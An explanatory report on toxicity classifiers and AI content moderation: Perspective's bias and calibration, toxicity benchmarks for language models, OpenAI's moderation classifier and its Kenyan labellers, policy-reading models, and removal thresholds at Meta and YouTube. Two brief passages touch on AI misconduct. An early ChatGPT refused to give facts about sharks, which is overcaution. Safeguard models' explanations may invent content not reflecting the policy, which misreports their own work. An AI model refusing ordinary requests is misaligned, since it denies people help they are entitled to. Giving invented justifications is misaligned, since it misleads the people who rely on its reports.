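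Even this interpretation may not hold outside Jigsaw's own test data. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw adjusted the scores on a collection in which half the comments were toxic. If 0.8 is the right probability there, the odds that a comment is toxic are 4 to 1. Suppose only 2% of comments on some other site are toxic, but toxic and harmless comments otherwise look the same as in Jigsaw's collection. The odds become

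4 × (0.02/0.98) = about 0.08,

which is a probability of about 7.5%.

Jigsaw advised against using Perspective for fully automated moderation. It suggested thresholds of 0.7 or 0.9 for research on harassment, and 0.9 or 0.95 for removing toxic text from training data, because lower thresholds increase the risk of bias.

### Identity terms and dialects

Jigsaw found some of the bias itself. Its engineers' slides on false positives show that a model trained without any correction gave "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" a toxicity score of 0.82. Frequently attacked groups come up disproportionately in abusive comments, so a model can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of abuse.

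In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found a similar problem with African American English. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although the second sentence means the same thing in that dialect and is not rude.

Sap and colleagues also compared Perspective's scores with estimates of each tweet's dialect. In two collections of tweets that others had assembled to study abuse, the correlation between African American English and toxicity scores was 0.31 and 0.45. In 100,000 random tweets it was only 0.06, so dialect explained less than 1% of the variation in scores. The bias can be severe for particular phrases and still have little effect on the average tweet. The researchers assumed that neither dialect is inherently more toxic, and if that is wrong, part of the correlation is not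 bias.

Classifiers that the team trained on the two collections had larger errors. One wrongly labelled 46% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. The team did not measure Perspective's false-positive rate.

Some of the bias comes from the raters. In an experiment with 1,351 tweets, raters thought 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. This share fell to 33.1% when the instructions mentioned the tweet's dialect and to 30.1% when they mentioned the author's likely race. Perspective's raters saw only the text. A model trained to reproduce their judgements will reproduce this bias, even if it learns accurately.

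### Grading a language model's worst answer

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, turned the score into a test for language models:

1. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages that people had linked to on Reddit, with 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and cut each sentence in half.
2. They gave a language model the first half as a prompt and had it write up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words). They repeated this 25 times for each prompt.
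3. They scored every continuation with Perspective.
4. They took the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt and averaged these over all the prompts.

The result is the expected maximum toxicity:

expected maximum toxicity = (1/*N*) × Σ max(*s*₁, …, *s*₂₅),

where *N* is the number of prompts and *s*₁ to *s*₂₅ are the scores of one prompt's continuations. If the highest scores for two prompts are 0.9 and 0.3, the expected maximum toxicity is 0.6, even if the other 48 continuations score close to zero.

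GPT-3's highest toxicity score across 25 continuations of a prompt averaged 0.75 for toxic prompts and 0.52 for harmless ones. Half of the harmless prompts led to at least one continuation with a score of 0.5 or more. If every prompt carried the same risk, a rate of only 2.7% per continuation would produce this result, since 1 − 0.973^25 is about 50%. The average rate would be higher if some prompts were riskier than others. Even 2.7% is too high for many products. *GLaM* (2021), a Google paper that tested a model on the same prompts, says that even 1 toxic suggestion in 100 would probably be a serious problem.

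Taking the highest of 25 scores also magnifies the classifier's mistakes. Suppose a model never writes anything toxic, but Perspective wrongly gives 1% of its continuations a score above 0.5. The share of prompts with at least one "toxic" continuation would be

1 − 0.99^25 = about 22%.

Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective against their own judgement. They agreed with it on 88 of 100 web documents but only 80 of 100 texts written by GPT-2, an early sign that Perspective was less reliable on machine-written text.

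Gehman and colleagues then tried to make GPT-2 less toxic. Blocking a list of swearwords lowered the share of harmless prompts that led to a toxic continuation only slightly, from 48% to 43%. Further training on non-toxic documents reduced it to 23%. A method called PPLM reduced it to 17% by using a small toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal calculations as it wrote, but each continuation took 14 seconds instead of 0.2. They warned that filtering training data with Perspective could remove text by African American authors and make models work less well for them.

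### What happened when DeepMind optimised the score

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested this concern at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They trained versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on web text after removing documents that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 on Perspective. They also tried filtering the output. The model generated up to four continuations, stopping if a second classifier gave one a very low toxicity score. If none scored that low, it returned the one with the lowest score.

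The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5.

| Version of the model | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No added filter | 44% | 87% |
| Training data filtered at 0.05 | 17% | 41% |
| Output filtered | 5% | 31% |
| Both | 1% | 8% |

By this measure, the two filters together had nearly solved the problem for harmless prompts. To check whether people agreed, the team adapted Perspective's rating instructions and had at least three raters judge each of 300 continuations from each version of the model. The raters found the filtered models less toxic on average, so the improvement was partly real.

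But the score became a poor measure of the toxicity that remained. Raters judged far fewer of the continuations scoring above 0.75 to be toxic than the scores implied, and after the strongest filtering most were false positives. The correlation between Perspective's scores and human ratings fell from 0.49 for the original model to 0.30 with filtered training data and 0.17 with both filters. Adding PPLM to both filters brought the correlation back to 0.49, but that version produced only three continuations in the highest score range for people to judge.

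Many of the doubtful cases mentioned minorities. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the original model's continuations that scored above 0.5, but in 30.2% of those from the model with the most heavily filtered training data. One of the researchers read 50 such continuations and judged about a third harmless, a third toxic and a third unclear.

Filtering also made the model worse at predicting text by and about minorities. The original model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, but filtering worsened its predictions about women more. Among the ethnic groups tested, filtering most worsened predictions of text about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best. The original model already predicted tweets in African American English poorly, and filtering worsened those predictions more than it did for tweets in white-aligned English. *Detoxifying Language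 Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports the same pattern for dialect with other methods.

The thresholds help explain the damage. Filtering at 0.05 removed 78% of the original training documents, but only 0.6% of all the documents had scored 0.5 or more, so nearly all the deleted ones were probably harmless by Perspective's own scores. The resulting model predicted text about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered data. A threshold of 0.2 kept 85% of the documents, but 28% of harmless prompts still led to a toxic continuation. Welbl and colleagues thought a less biased classifier might avoid some of this trade-off.

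### Why a borrowed classifier misleads

A classifier learns which features go with toxicity in its training examples, but those features may not indicate toxicity in other text. Perspective learned from online comments, while a language model also writes news, fiction and encyclopaedia entries, where the word "gay" or a quoted insult is less likely to be an attack. The test stopped the model after a fixed number of tokens, which could cut a longer word down to "ass".

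The definition of toxicity also fits machine-written text poorly. It depends on whether a comment is likely to make a reader leave a discussion, but a language model's continuation may not be part of one. Whether a reclaimed slur is offensive depends on who uses it, and a language model does not belong to any group. Welbl and colleagues' raters were unsure how to treat reclaimed slurs, satire, rudeness about Nazis and neutral reports of violence.

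These errors matter more when developers optimise a model against the score, which is an instance of Goodhart's law. For example, developers might have a model write 10,000 continuations, then use the score to filter its training data and output.

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic and flagged | 300 | 15 |
| Harmless but flagged | 100 | 60 |
| Toxic but missed | 100 | 100 |
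| Total flagged | 400 | 75 |
| Total toxic | 400 | 115 |

Before filtering, the classifier's false positives and false negatives cancel out, so it gives the right total. Filtering then removes most of the toxic text the classifier recognises but none of what it misses. The measured rate falls by 81% and the real rate by 71%. Precision drops from 75% to 20%, although the classifier has not changed. If developers keep filtering, most of the text they remove will be harmless.

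Filtering with a different classifier only partly solves this problem. Welbl and colleagues used a separate classifier for their output filter so that Perspective would not both filter and grade the output, but they had trained that classifier on online comments too, so it could share many of Perspective's mistakes. Human ratings of a fresh sample after each round of filtering would reveal the problem, at least for the text that raters see.

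### Changing scores and the end of Perspective

Jigsaw also sometimes retrained Perspective without announcing the update. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the RealToxicityPrompts collection in February 2023 for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). The number of prompts scored as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was identical.

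The team then rescored old answers from 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark of language models. One OpenAI model, text-curie-001, moved from 35th place to 23rd on the same answers, though the least toxic models hardly moved. Newer versions of Perspective generally gave lower scores, so researchers who compared new results with older published ones could mistake a change in the classifier for an improvement in their method. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring all the text at the same time.

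Nothing had fully replaced Perspective by 2026. Hartmann and colleagues list several alternatives:

- Detoxify is an open classifier trained on Jigsaw's public data, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18.
- OpenAI's free moderation service sorts content into 13 categories, but the model behind its "latest" version can change, as Perspective did.
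- Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are downloadable models that apply a written policy, which the next section explains.

Developers also use general-purpose language models as graders, as OpenAI did when it forecast GPT-5.4's misbehaviour. Such a grader can use the whole conversation and a more detailed definition of harm, but it can still make the same errors as the model it grades. Hartmann and colleagues recommend publishing the grader's instructions and settings, and using human labels where possible. They cite the non-profit MLCommons as an example of how to run a successor to Perspective. MLCommons maintains a public benchmark, AILuminate, in numbered versions, though AILuminate is not a toxicity tool. They also caution that Perspective's faults are unusually well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, so closed competitors may be no better.

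Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says Perspective's last day of service will be 31 December 2026. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February 2026 and is not helping users move to another tool. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate toxicity service. Users on a support forum run by Discourse, which makes software for online communities, were already discussing general-purpose language models as a replacement.

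After the closure, researchers will not be able to score a new model's answers with Perspective or rescore old ones. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 collections, which will let others compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same material. They have also asked Jigsaw to release Perspective's models, which would let researchers keep scoring new text.

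## OpenAI's moderation filter and models that read the policy

Perspective's concept of toxicity came from online discussions and often fitted language models' writing badly. In August 2022, OpenAI described a classifier it had built for its own models' text inputs and outputs. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) covers every stage of the work, much of which resembles what Google had done with advertisements a decade earlier. A year later, OpenAI published a different approach, in which a language model reads the written policy and applies it directly.

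### Categories and instructions

The classifier gives each text eight scores. Five are for broad categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The other three are for especially severe material: sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence. These separate scores partly measure severity, which Perspective's score does not. The scheme also lists what is allowed, such as sex education or quoting a hateful remark to comment on it.

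Narrow subcategories reduced disagreement among raters. When instructions were vague, raters fell back on their own judgement and produced inconsistent labels that made the model harder to train. OpenAI therefore met regularly to discuss texts that its outside raters and its own auditors had labelled differently, then added definitions and examples to the instructions. The categories still ignore some context. For example, "I will kill you" counts as violence, though it may be harmless in a novel.

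### Finding rare examples

In a sample of prompts from OpenAI's users, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. Raters reading random prompts would have to get through nearly 600,000 to find 100 such threats. OpenAI chose texts for them in three steps:

1. It took a large random sample of production traffic, masked personal details, and scored every text with its latest classifier.
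2. It picked some texts at random, some that scored above a threshold, and some with scores closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least sure.
3. It adjusted the mixture so that common kinds of text did not crowd out the rest. Each kind got a weight proportional to the square root of its size, so a kind that was 100 times as common as another got only 10 times the weight.

After raters labelled these texts, OpenAI retrained the classifier and repeated the process. Google's ad filter also combined random, high-scoring and uncertain examples, for much the same reasons.

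Markov and colleagues compared this procedure with random sampling. Both methods began with 6,000 public examples and added about 2,000 labelled texts from production traffic in each of three rounds. About 40% of the texts the procedure selected broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. For hateful threats, the shares were 0.67% and 0.03%, or roughly 40 examples and 2. The classifier also improved more in every category when trained on the selected texts.

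Markov and colleagues credit the selection of uncertain examples to 1994 research on text classification and do not cite Google's ad filter, so the resemblance between the two filters is not evidence of copying. They mention YouTube and Reddit as platforms that already had large moderation systems. OpenAI did borrow moderation data, training the classifier partly on comments that Jigsaw had published.

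### Checking the labels

When violations are this rare, a rater's rate of agreement with auditors means as little as a classifier's accuracy. OpenAI's auditors instead checked 20 texts in each category. Ten were texts that raters had labelled as violations, which reveal false alarms, and ten were texts that the classifier scored above 50%, which reveal some of the violations that raters missed. The auditors summarised the results with the F1 score:

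F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose an auditor agrees with 8 of the first 10 labels. Among the other 10 texts, the auditor finds 7 violations. The rater had marked 4 of those 7 and none of the other 3 texts. The rater's precision is 12 out of 14, recall is 12 out of 15, and F1 is 0.83. Violations that both the rater and the classifier missed appear in neither group, so true recall could be lower.

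Senior experts at Google had checked junior raters in a similar way. OpenAI added an automatic check. It split the training data in half, trained a model on each half, and used each model to score the other half. Auditors then reviewed a sample of the texts whose labels disagreed with the model's score. If more than 30% of the sampled labels were wrong, raters relabelled all the texts where the two disagreed.

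### What synthetic examples added

OpenAI could find few examples of self-harm text to start from, so it had GPT-3 write some. A template specified details such as the narrator, the type of text and a word that had to appear, and random choices kept the results varied. Google's 2011 filter, which predates models that could write convincing text, had no such step.

Synthetic text also helped with bias. An early version of the classifier classified the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. OpenAI wrote templates that called something selfish or foolish, then filled in either a group of people or an object, such as a black blanket. It labelled only the sentences about people as hateful, which trained the classifier not to treat an insult or a group's name as hateful by itself.

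The table shows how much each source of data helped. Each score is the precision averaged over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1, while random guessing gets a score about equal to the share of texts that break the rule.

| Training data | Hate | Self-harm | Graphic violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | 0.417 | 0.063 | 0.165 |
| With 69,000 synthetic examples added | 0.551 | 0.086 | 0.093 |
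| With 60,000 production examples also added | 0.843 | 0.621 | 0.443 |

Synthetic examples made the classifier better at detecting hate but worse at recognising graphic violence. Labelled production traffic made the biggest difference in all three categories. Public datasets contain mostly short texts from places like Twitter and Wikipedia, while OpenAI's customers sent much longer ones.

Testers still found mistakes. The classifier gave high hate scores to text containing a "#", probably because many of its hateful training examples were tweets, and it labeled "I hate black cats!" hateful. OpenAI added examples to correct such errors, but the word "gay" could still raise a text's hate score, as it had with Perspective. Only about 5% of the training examples were in languages other than English.

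OpenAI's classifier scored 0.80 for hate on the company's own public test set, compared with 0.69 for Perspective. On Jigsaw's comments, Perspective scored 0.98 for toxicity and OpenAI's classifier scored 0.93. Each classifier beat the other on text labelled according to its own company's definitions, so neither result shows which is better in general. On two hate speech datasets labelled by other researchers, OpenAI's classifier scored 0.03 and 0.05 higher than Perspective.

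### The people who labelled the text

According to Markov and colleagues, counsellors vetted OpenAI's raters before they started, and the raters had access to mental health support and could opt out at any time. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) gives a much harsher account, based on internal documents and interviews with four employees of Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company with an office in Nairobi.

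From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, some of which described child sexual abuse, torture and suicide in detail. About three dozen people labelled them. OpenAI confirmed that their work contributed to a detector it later built into ChatGPT. The labels probably helped train the classifier that Markov and colleagues describe, but this is not certain because they do not name their suppliers.

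Sama disputed much of what its workers said.

| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful, and for some only in groups | Individual or group sessions at any time |

All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally. The disagreement about workload also matters for label quality, because at 250 passages a shift a worker would have had just over two minutes for each one, and some were well over 1,000 words long. One worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story with ambiguous consent counted as sexual violence, but the document that Perrigo saw contains no answer.

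OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama said the rate also covered costs such as infrastructure, benefits and team leaders. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. It also said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty.

Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early, saying that OpenAI had asked it to collect images in illegal categories for a separate project. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse. The four workers said managers had told them the reason was an article that *TIME* had just published about Sama's work for Facebook. Most of the labellers moved to other tasks and lost a monthly bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material. Others lost their jobs.

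OpenAI and Facebook had both used Sama as a supplier. Sama provided most of Facebook's content moderation for Africa, according to *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023). Perrigo reports that Sama's moderators watched videos of executions and child abuse for as little as $1.50 an hour. Facebook said it required suppliers to offer "industry-leading pay, benefits and support". In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop all content moderation, cutting about 200 jobs in Nairobi.

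Former moderators have since sued. Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, reports a claim against Meta and Sama's Kenyan company for 120 million shillings a person, a little under $1 million. More than 100 former workers are seeking accountability, according to Nabiswa in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*. An important legal question is whether Meta is responsible for people it never formally employed. The dispute was still going on in November 2026, when a human rights group called for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing, according to Ngugi (2026) in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*.

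### The case against human moderators

Some people who have run moderation teams want software to take over most of this work. *Dave Willner on Moderating with AI* (Iyer, 2024) contains a talk by Willner, who helped write Facebook's early content rules and later led trust and safety at OpenAI. He compares improving moderators' working conditions to designing a better radiation suit when a robot could do the job.

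Willner also argues that people are bad at moderation. He thinks the harder problem is applying a rule consistently once everyone has agreed on it, though critics usually blame platforms' values. Few people can use a policy longer than about six pages while making a thousand decisions a day. Moderators work from a rough idea of the rules, so they are slow to adjust when the rules change. Many also leave quickly. Staff on Airbnb's outsourced safety teams stayed about nine months on average.

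People also read the same words differently. When Facebook first outsourced decisions about nudity to India, its rules listed specific violations and then banned anything else that was "sexually explicit". Moderators immediately began removing photos of people kissing and holding hands. Facebook also once asked twelve employees with a year's experience to independently identify images of child sexual abuse, and they agreed only about 40% of the time.

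That figure may sound worse than it is. If Willner meant that all twelve gave the same answer in 40% of cases, and their mistakes were independent, each gave the usual answer about 93% of the time (0.93^12 is about 0.4). Any two would have agreed in about 86% of cases.

Conventional classifiers learn from such decisions and reproduce their inconsistencies. They also need thousands of new labels whenever a policy changes. Willner therefore wanted a model that could read the policy itself. Within a week or two of getting access to GPT-4 in 2022, he and a few engineers had it matching his decisions more than 90% of the time. But 90% is not far above the 86% in the Facebook example, and he does not say how hard the cases were.

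He concedes that models have biases too, but thinks a fixed set of biases is easier to study than those of a workforce that changes every nine months. However, one model can repeat the same mistake in every decision, whereas different moderators' mistakes may partly cancel out.

Willner sees the same difficulty in training chatbots, because the training also depends on sorting examples into good and bad. An early version of ChatGPT that OpenAI had taught to avoid violence refused to give users facts about sharks.

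### Rewriting a vague rule

OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) turned the idea into a procedure for writing policies. Experts label a small set of examples, and GPT-4 labels the same examples using the policy, without seeing the experts' labels. Where the labels differ, the experts prompt GPT-4 to explain its labels, clarify the policy and repeat the process. OpenAI says this cuts the time needed to revise a policy from months to hours. A company can then use GPT-4's labels to train a much smaller model that costs less to run.

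In the spam example below, the messages and their correct labels come from a sample policy in OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), but the draft rules and the model's answers are invented.

- **Draft 1:** Spam is generally unsolicited or low-value promotion.
- **Draft 2:** A message is spam if it promotes something the recipient did not ask about and contains a link.
- **Draft 3:** A message is spam if it meets the test in draft 2, or if it repeats the same appeal three or more times.

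| Message | Expert | Model, draft 1 | Model, draft 2 | Model, draft 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Check out my Shopify course: shopcoach.biz" | Spam | Spam | Spam | Spam |
| "This tool changes lives." | Allowed | Spam | Allowed | Allowed |
| "JOIN NOW JOIN NOW JOIN NOW" | Spam | Spam | Allowed | Spam |

The model's answer about the second message is that vague praise for a product is low-value promotion. That is a fair reading of draft 1, so the rule is at fault. Draft 2 fixes this problem but lets the repeated appeal through because that message has no link. Draft 3 classifies all three messages correctly.

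The expert may also be the one who is wrong. Iyer notes that a model's reasoning once changed Willner's mind about a decision. If experts revise a policy until it fits a few examples, it may fit only those, so they should test the final draft on new ones, as Google did with its retrained ad models.

### Models built to apply a policy

In October 2025, OpenAI released two downloadable models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. A user supplies a policy and a text, and the model returns a label along with its reasoning. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares them with other OpenAI models. In the first test, a model had to apply several policies at once and got credit only if every label was right. The other two columns give F1 scores, one for the public test set Markov and colleagues released and one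 for ToxicChat, a collection of messages people sent to a chatbot.

| Model | Several policies at once | 2022 test set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

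A score of 46.3% is better than it looks. If the test used five policies and mistakes were independent, a model with that score would be right about each policy 86% of the time. Training models to follow policies clearly helped on this test but made little difference on the other two tests.

OpenAI also reports that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. Reading a policy takes more time and computing power than running a conventional classifier. OpenAI therefore uses small classifiers to select the content its Safety Reasoner examines, and sometimes shows the user an answer before the Safety Reasoner has finished checking it. Even so, according to TechInformed, safety reasoning took up to 16% of the computing power in some of OpenAI's launches.

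The models' explanations need checking too. OpenAI warns that a model's reasoning may include invented content that does not reflect the policy it was given. A plausible explanation can help an expert find a fault in a rule, as in the spam example, but it does not prove that the model followed the rule.

Results also depend on how people write the policy. OpenAI advises them to avoid words such as "generally" and "usually", include examples close to the boundary, and state which rule takes priority. It found that adding more policies to a prompt reduces accuracy by a small but meaningful amount. Willner had expected models to do better than people partly because they can take in hundreds of pages. OpenAI's models can handle a policy of about 10,000 tokens, but early tests suggested that 400 to 600 tokens, or about a page, works best.

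Showing a model past decisions alongside the rules has mixed effects. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested Jev and Laya, two models that read ordinary text but return only a choice or a score, on five collections of posts, including one based on 41 categories in Facebook's hate speech policy. They usually gave the model the five most similar past cases for each new post. This generally helped Jev choose the right rule. It often changed how many posts Laya flagged without making it better at telling violations from harmless posts, much as moving a threshold would. Jev's confidence scores were useful in several tests for deciding which cases to send to people, but they were not consistently well calibrated.

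### Back to the platforms

By 2025, AI companies were supplying tools to the content moderation field, whose methods resembled their own. OpenAI wrote the user guide for gpt-oss-safeguard with ROOST, which makes free safety software for platforms, and the chat platform Discord gave early feedback on the model. The guide explains how to connect the model to ROOST's rules engine, so that simple rules settle clear cases and the model reads only the ambiguous ones.

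Meta is making a similar change with its own systems. It credits language models with reducing nudity on Facebook, though its March 2026 announcement refers only to "advanced AI systems". Meta says these cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier technology covered about 80 languages. It compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and promises to switch only after the system has consistently outperformed existing methods. Its early results include:

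- One system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught.
- Systems looking for adult sexual solicitation found more than twice as many violations as people did, with a mistake rate over 60% lower.
- User reports of accounts impersonating prominent people fell by 80%.

The announcement gives no sample sizes and does not define a mistake. If the mistake rate is the share of removals that were wrong, the number of wrongful removals fell by less than 60%. For example, reviewers who removed 100 violating posts and 25 innocent ones would have a mistake rate of 20%. A system that removed 200 violating posts with a mistake rate of 8% would also remove about 17 innocent ones, only about 30% fewer. The fall in impersonation reports is also indirect evidence, since people may report less for other reasons.

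Anyone can download gpt-oss-safeguard and test it on posts they have labelled themselves, but outsiders cannot test Meta's enforcement systems this way. They can check whether the claimed improvements appear in Meta's published figures for prevalence and precision, but those figures also depend on Meta's own labels.

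## Setting removal and refusal thresholds at Meta and Anthropic

Even if a classifier applies a policy well, the company using it has to decide how sure to be before acting. Meta and Anthropic have chosen very different thresholds, largely because their mistakes have different consequences.

### Weighing two kinds of mistake

Suppose a classifier gives a post a calibrated probability *p* of breaking a rule. Removing the post does harm *C*₁ if it is innocent, and leaving it up does harm *C*₂ if it breaks the rule. On average,

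cost of removing = (1 − *p*) × *C*₁

cost of leaving it up = *p* × *C*₂.

Removing the post is better when the first cost is smaller than the second, which happens when

*p* > *C*₁ / (*C*₁ + *C*₂).

If a wrongful removal and a miss are equally bad, the removal threshold is 50%. If a wrongful removal is three times as bad as a miss, it is 75%. The threshold depends only on how many times worse one mistake is than the other, so nobody has to measure how bad either is on its own.

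By the same rule, a company that acts only above a threshold *T* behaves as if a wrongful action were *T*/(1 − *T*) times as bad as a miss, even if nobody there has thought of it that way.

### Suspected scam advertisers

In November 2025, the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz described internal Meta documents about fraudulent advertising in an article reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95% certain that the advertiser was committing fraud. This threshold amounts to counting a wrongful ban as 19 times as bad as a failure to ban a fraudster (0.95/0.05 = 19). If 100 advertisers each had a 90% chance of being fraudulent, Meta would ban none of them under this rule, although banning them all would stop about 90 fraudsters and wrongly remove about 10 honest businesses.

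Meta did have a milder response. From 2024 it charged likely scammers more to win its ad auctions, which it called "penalty bids". This changes the calculation, because the alternative to a ban is no longer to do nothing. Suppose the higher prices halve the harm a scammer does, and cost an honest advertiser a tenth as much as a ban would. Replacing the penalty with a ban then costs an extra 0.9*C*₁ if the advertiser is honest and saves 0.5*C*₂ if it is a scammer. At a 95% threshold these balance when

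0.05 × 0.9*C*₁ = 0.95 × 0.5*C*₂,

so a wrongful ban counts as about 11 times as bad as a miss instead of 19. That still favours the advertiser heavily.

Banning an advertiser also cost Meta revenue. According to the documents, Meta earned about $7 billion a year from "higher risk" scam ads. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted advertisers could not take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million, including revenue lost from honest ads blocked by mistake. Meta earned $3.5 billion over six months from the scam ads that carried the most legal risk, so the limit would have covered less than 4% of that income. Meta also gave big spenders more leeway, allowing some large accounts to collect more than 500 strikes, while it blocked a small advertiser after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times. An advertiser with more strikes should be more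 likely to be committing fraud, so the difference is hard to explain unless Meta considered it more costly to lose a large customer.

Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, said the documents gave a selective view. He said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and that penalty bids were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive. In tests, the penalty bids had reduced scam reports and, slightly, total ad revenue. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Meta later reported removing more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. That total is hard to compare with the 15 billion higher-risk scam ads that, according to the documents, users saw every day, because one ad can appear on millions of screens.

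A lower threshold would not have solved the whole problem. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, its staff found that only 23% broke the written rules. But a special team that enforced the rules more strictly cut ads for scams and other banned products from 19% to 9% of Meta's advertising revenue from China in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen back to about 16%. Stone said the team had always been temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

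### When the reviewers went home

The COVID-19 pandemic made it much harder for platforms to leave doubtful cases to human reviewers. In March 2020, YouTube and Facebook sent many reviewers home and relied more on software.

YouTube said it had to risk removing either too little content or too much, and chose to risk removing too much. For violent extremism and child safety, it accepted lower accuracy to catch more violations, and its transparency figures reflect this.

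| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 160,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 49% |

Removals nearly doubled, and reinstatements almost quadrupled. Reinstated videos were still only 1.4% of all those removed, but fewer than 3% of removals led to an appeal, so the real error rate was probably higher. YouTube also stopped giving most channels a strike when software alone had removed a video. Each mistake therefore did less harm to the creator, and a smaller *C*₁ justifies a lower threshold under the threshold rule.

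Facebook acted on 22.5 million pieces of hate speech in the second quarter, up from 9.6 million, partly because it had extended its software to more languages. Its actions on posts about suicide and self-injury, which depended more on human reviewers, fell from 1.7 million to 911,000. Facebook could not always offer appeals during this period, so the number of posts it restored does not show how many mistakes it made.

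Neither company ran a controlled experiment. The pandemic also changed what people posted, so some of the extra removals may have reflected extra violations. But the share of YouTube appeals that succeeded doubled, which a rise in violations alone would not explain, and this is fairly good evidence that YouTube's accuracy fell.

### Meta's change of January 2025

In January 2025, Meta moved in the opposite direction, announcing that it would raise the level of confidence its software required to remove a post. The software would search mainly for illegal material and severe violations such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. For lesser violations, Meta would wait for a user to report the post. Meta estimated at the time that one or two of every ten removals might have been mistakes.

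By the second quarter, Meta had cut weekly enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%. It acknowledged that the changes had made violent and graphic content more common on Facebook, and it had taken further steps to limit the increase.

In the third quarter of 2025, the worldwide precision of Meta's removals, meaning the share that were correct, was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026, Meta put it at about 91% on Facebook and about 92% on Instagram. Between those dates, a software bug very briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals.

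Meta also reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Users produced hundreds of billions of items in the quarter, and with 200 billion items, a rate just under 0.1% would mean almost 200 million wrongful removals.

Fewer mistakes can come from better judgement or from removing less. Suppose Meta used to make 1,000 removals, of which 16% were wrong, and then cut mistakes by 75% and reached a precision of 90%.

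| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 160 | 40 |
| Correct removals | 840 | 360 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 |

In this example, Meta makes 120 fewer mistakes but also removes 480 fewer posts that break its rules. The real trade-off may have been milder, because the 75% covers only the United States and the precision figures cover the world. Meta also narrowed some of its rules in January 2025, so some of the posts it stopped removing were no longer violations. But the example shows why critics are not reassured by precision alone, which doesn't measure how many harmful posts stay up.

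The Center for Countering Digital Hate blames lax enforcement for the rise in hateful comments it found on Facebook. Meta says that the prevalence of violating content stayed consistent in most categories. But if narrower rules mean that Meta no longer counts some hateful remarks as violations, people can see more of those remarks without any rise in measured prevalence.

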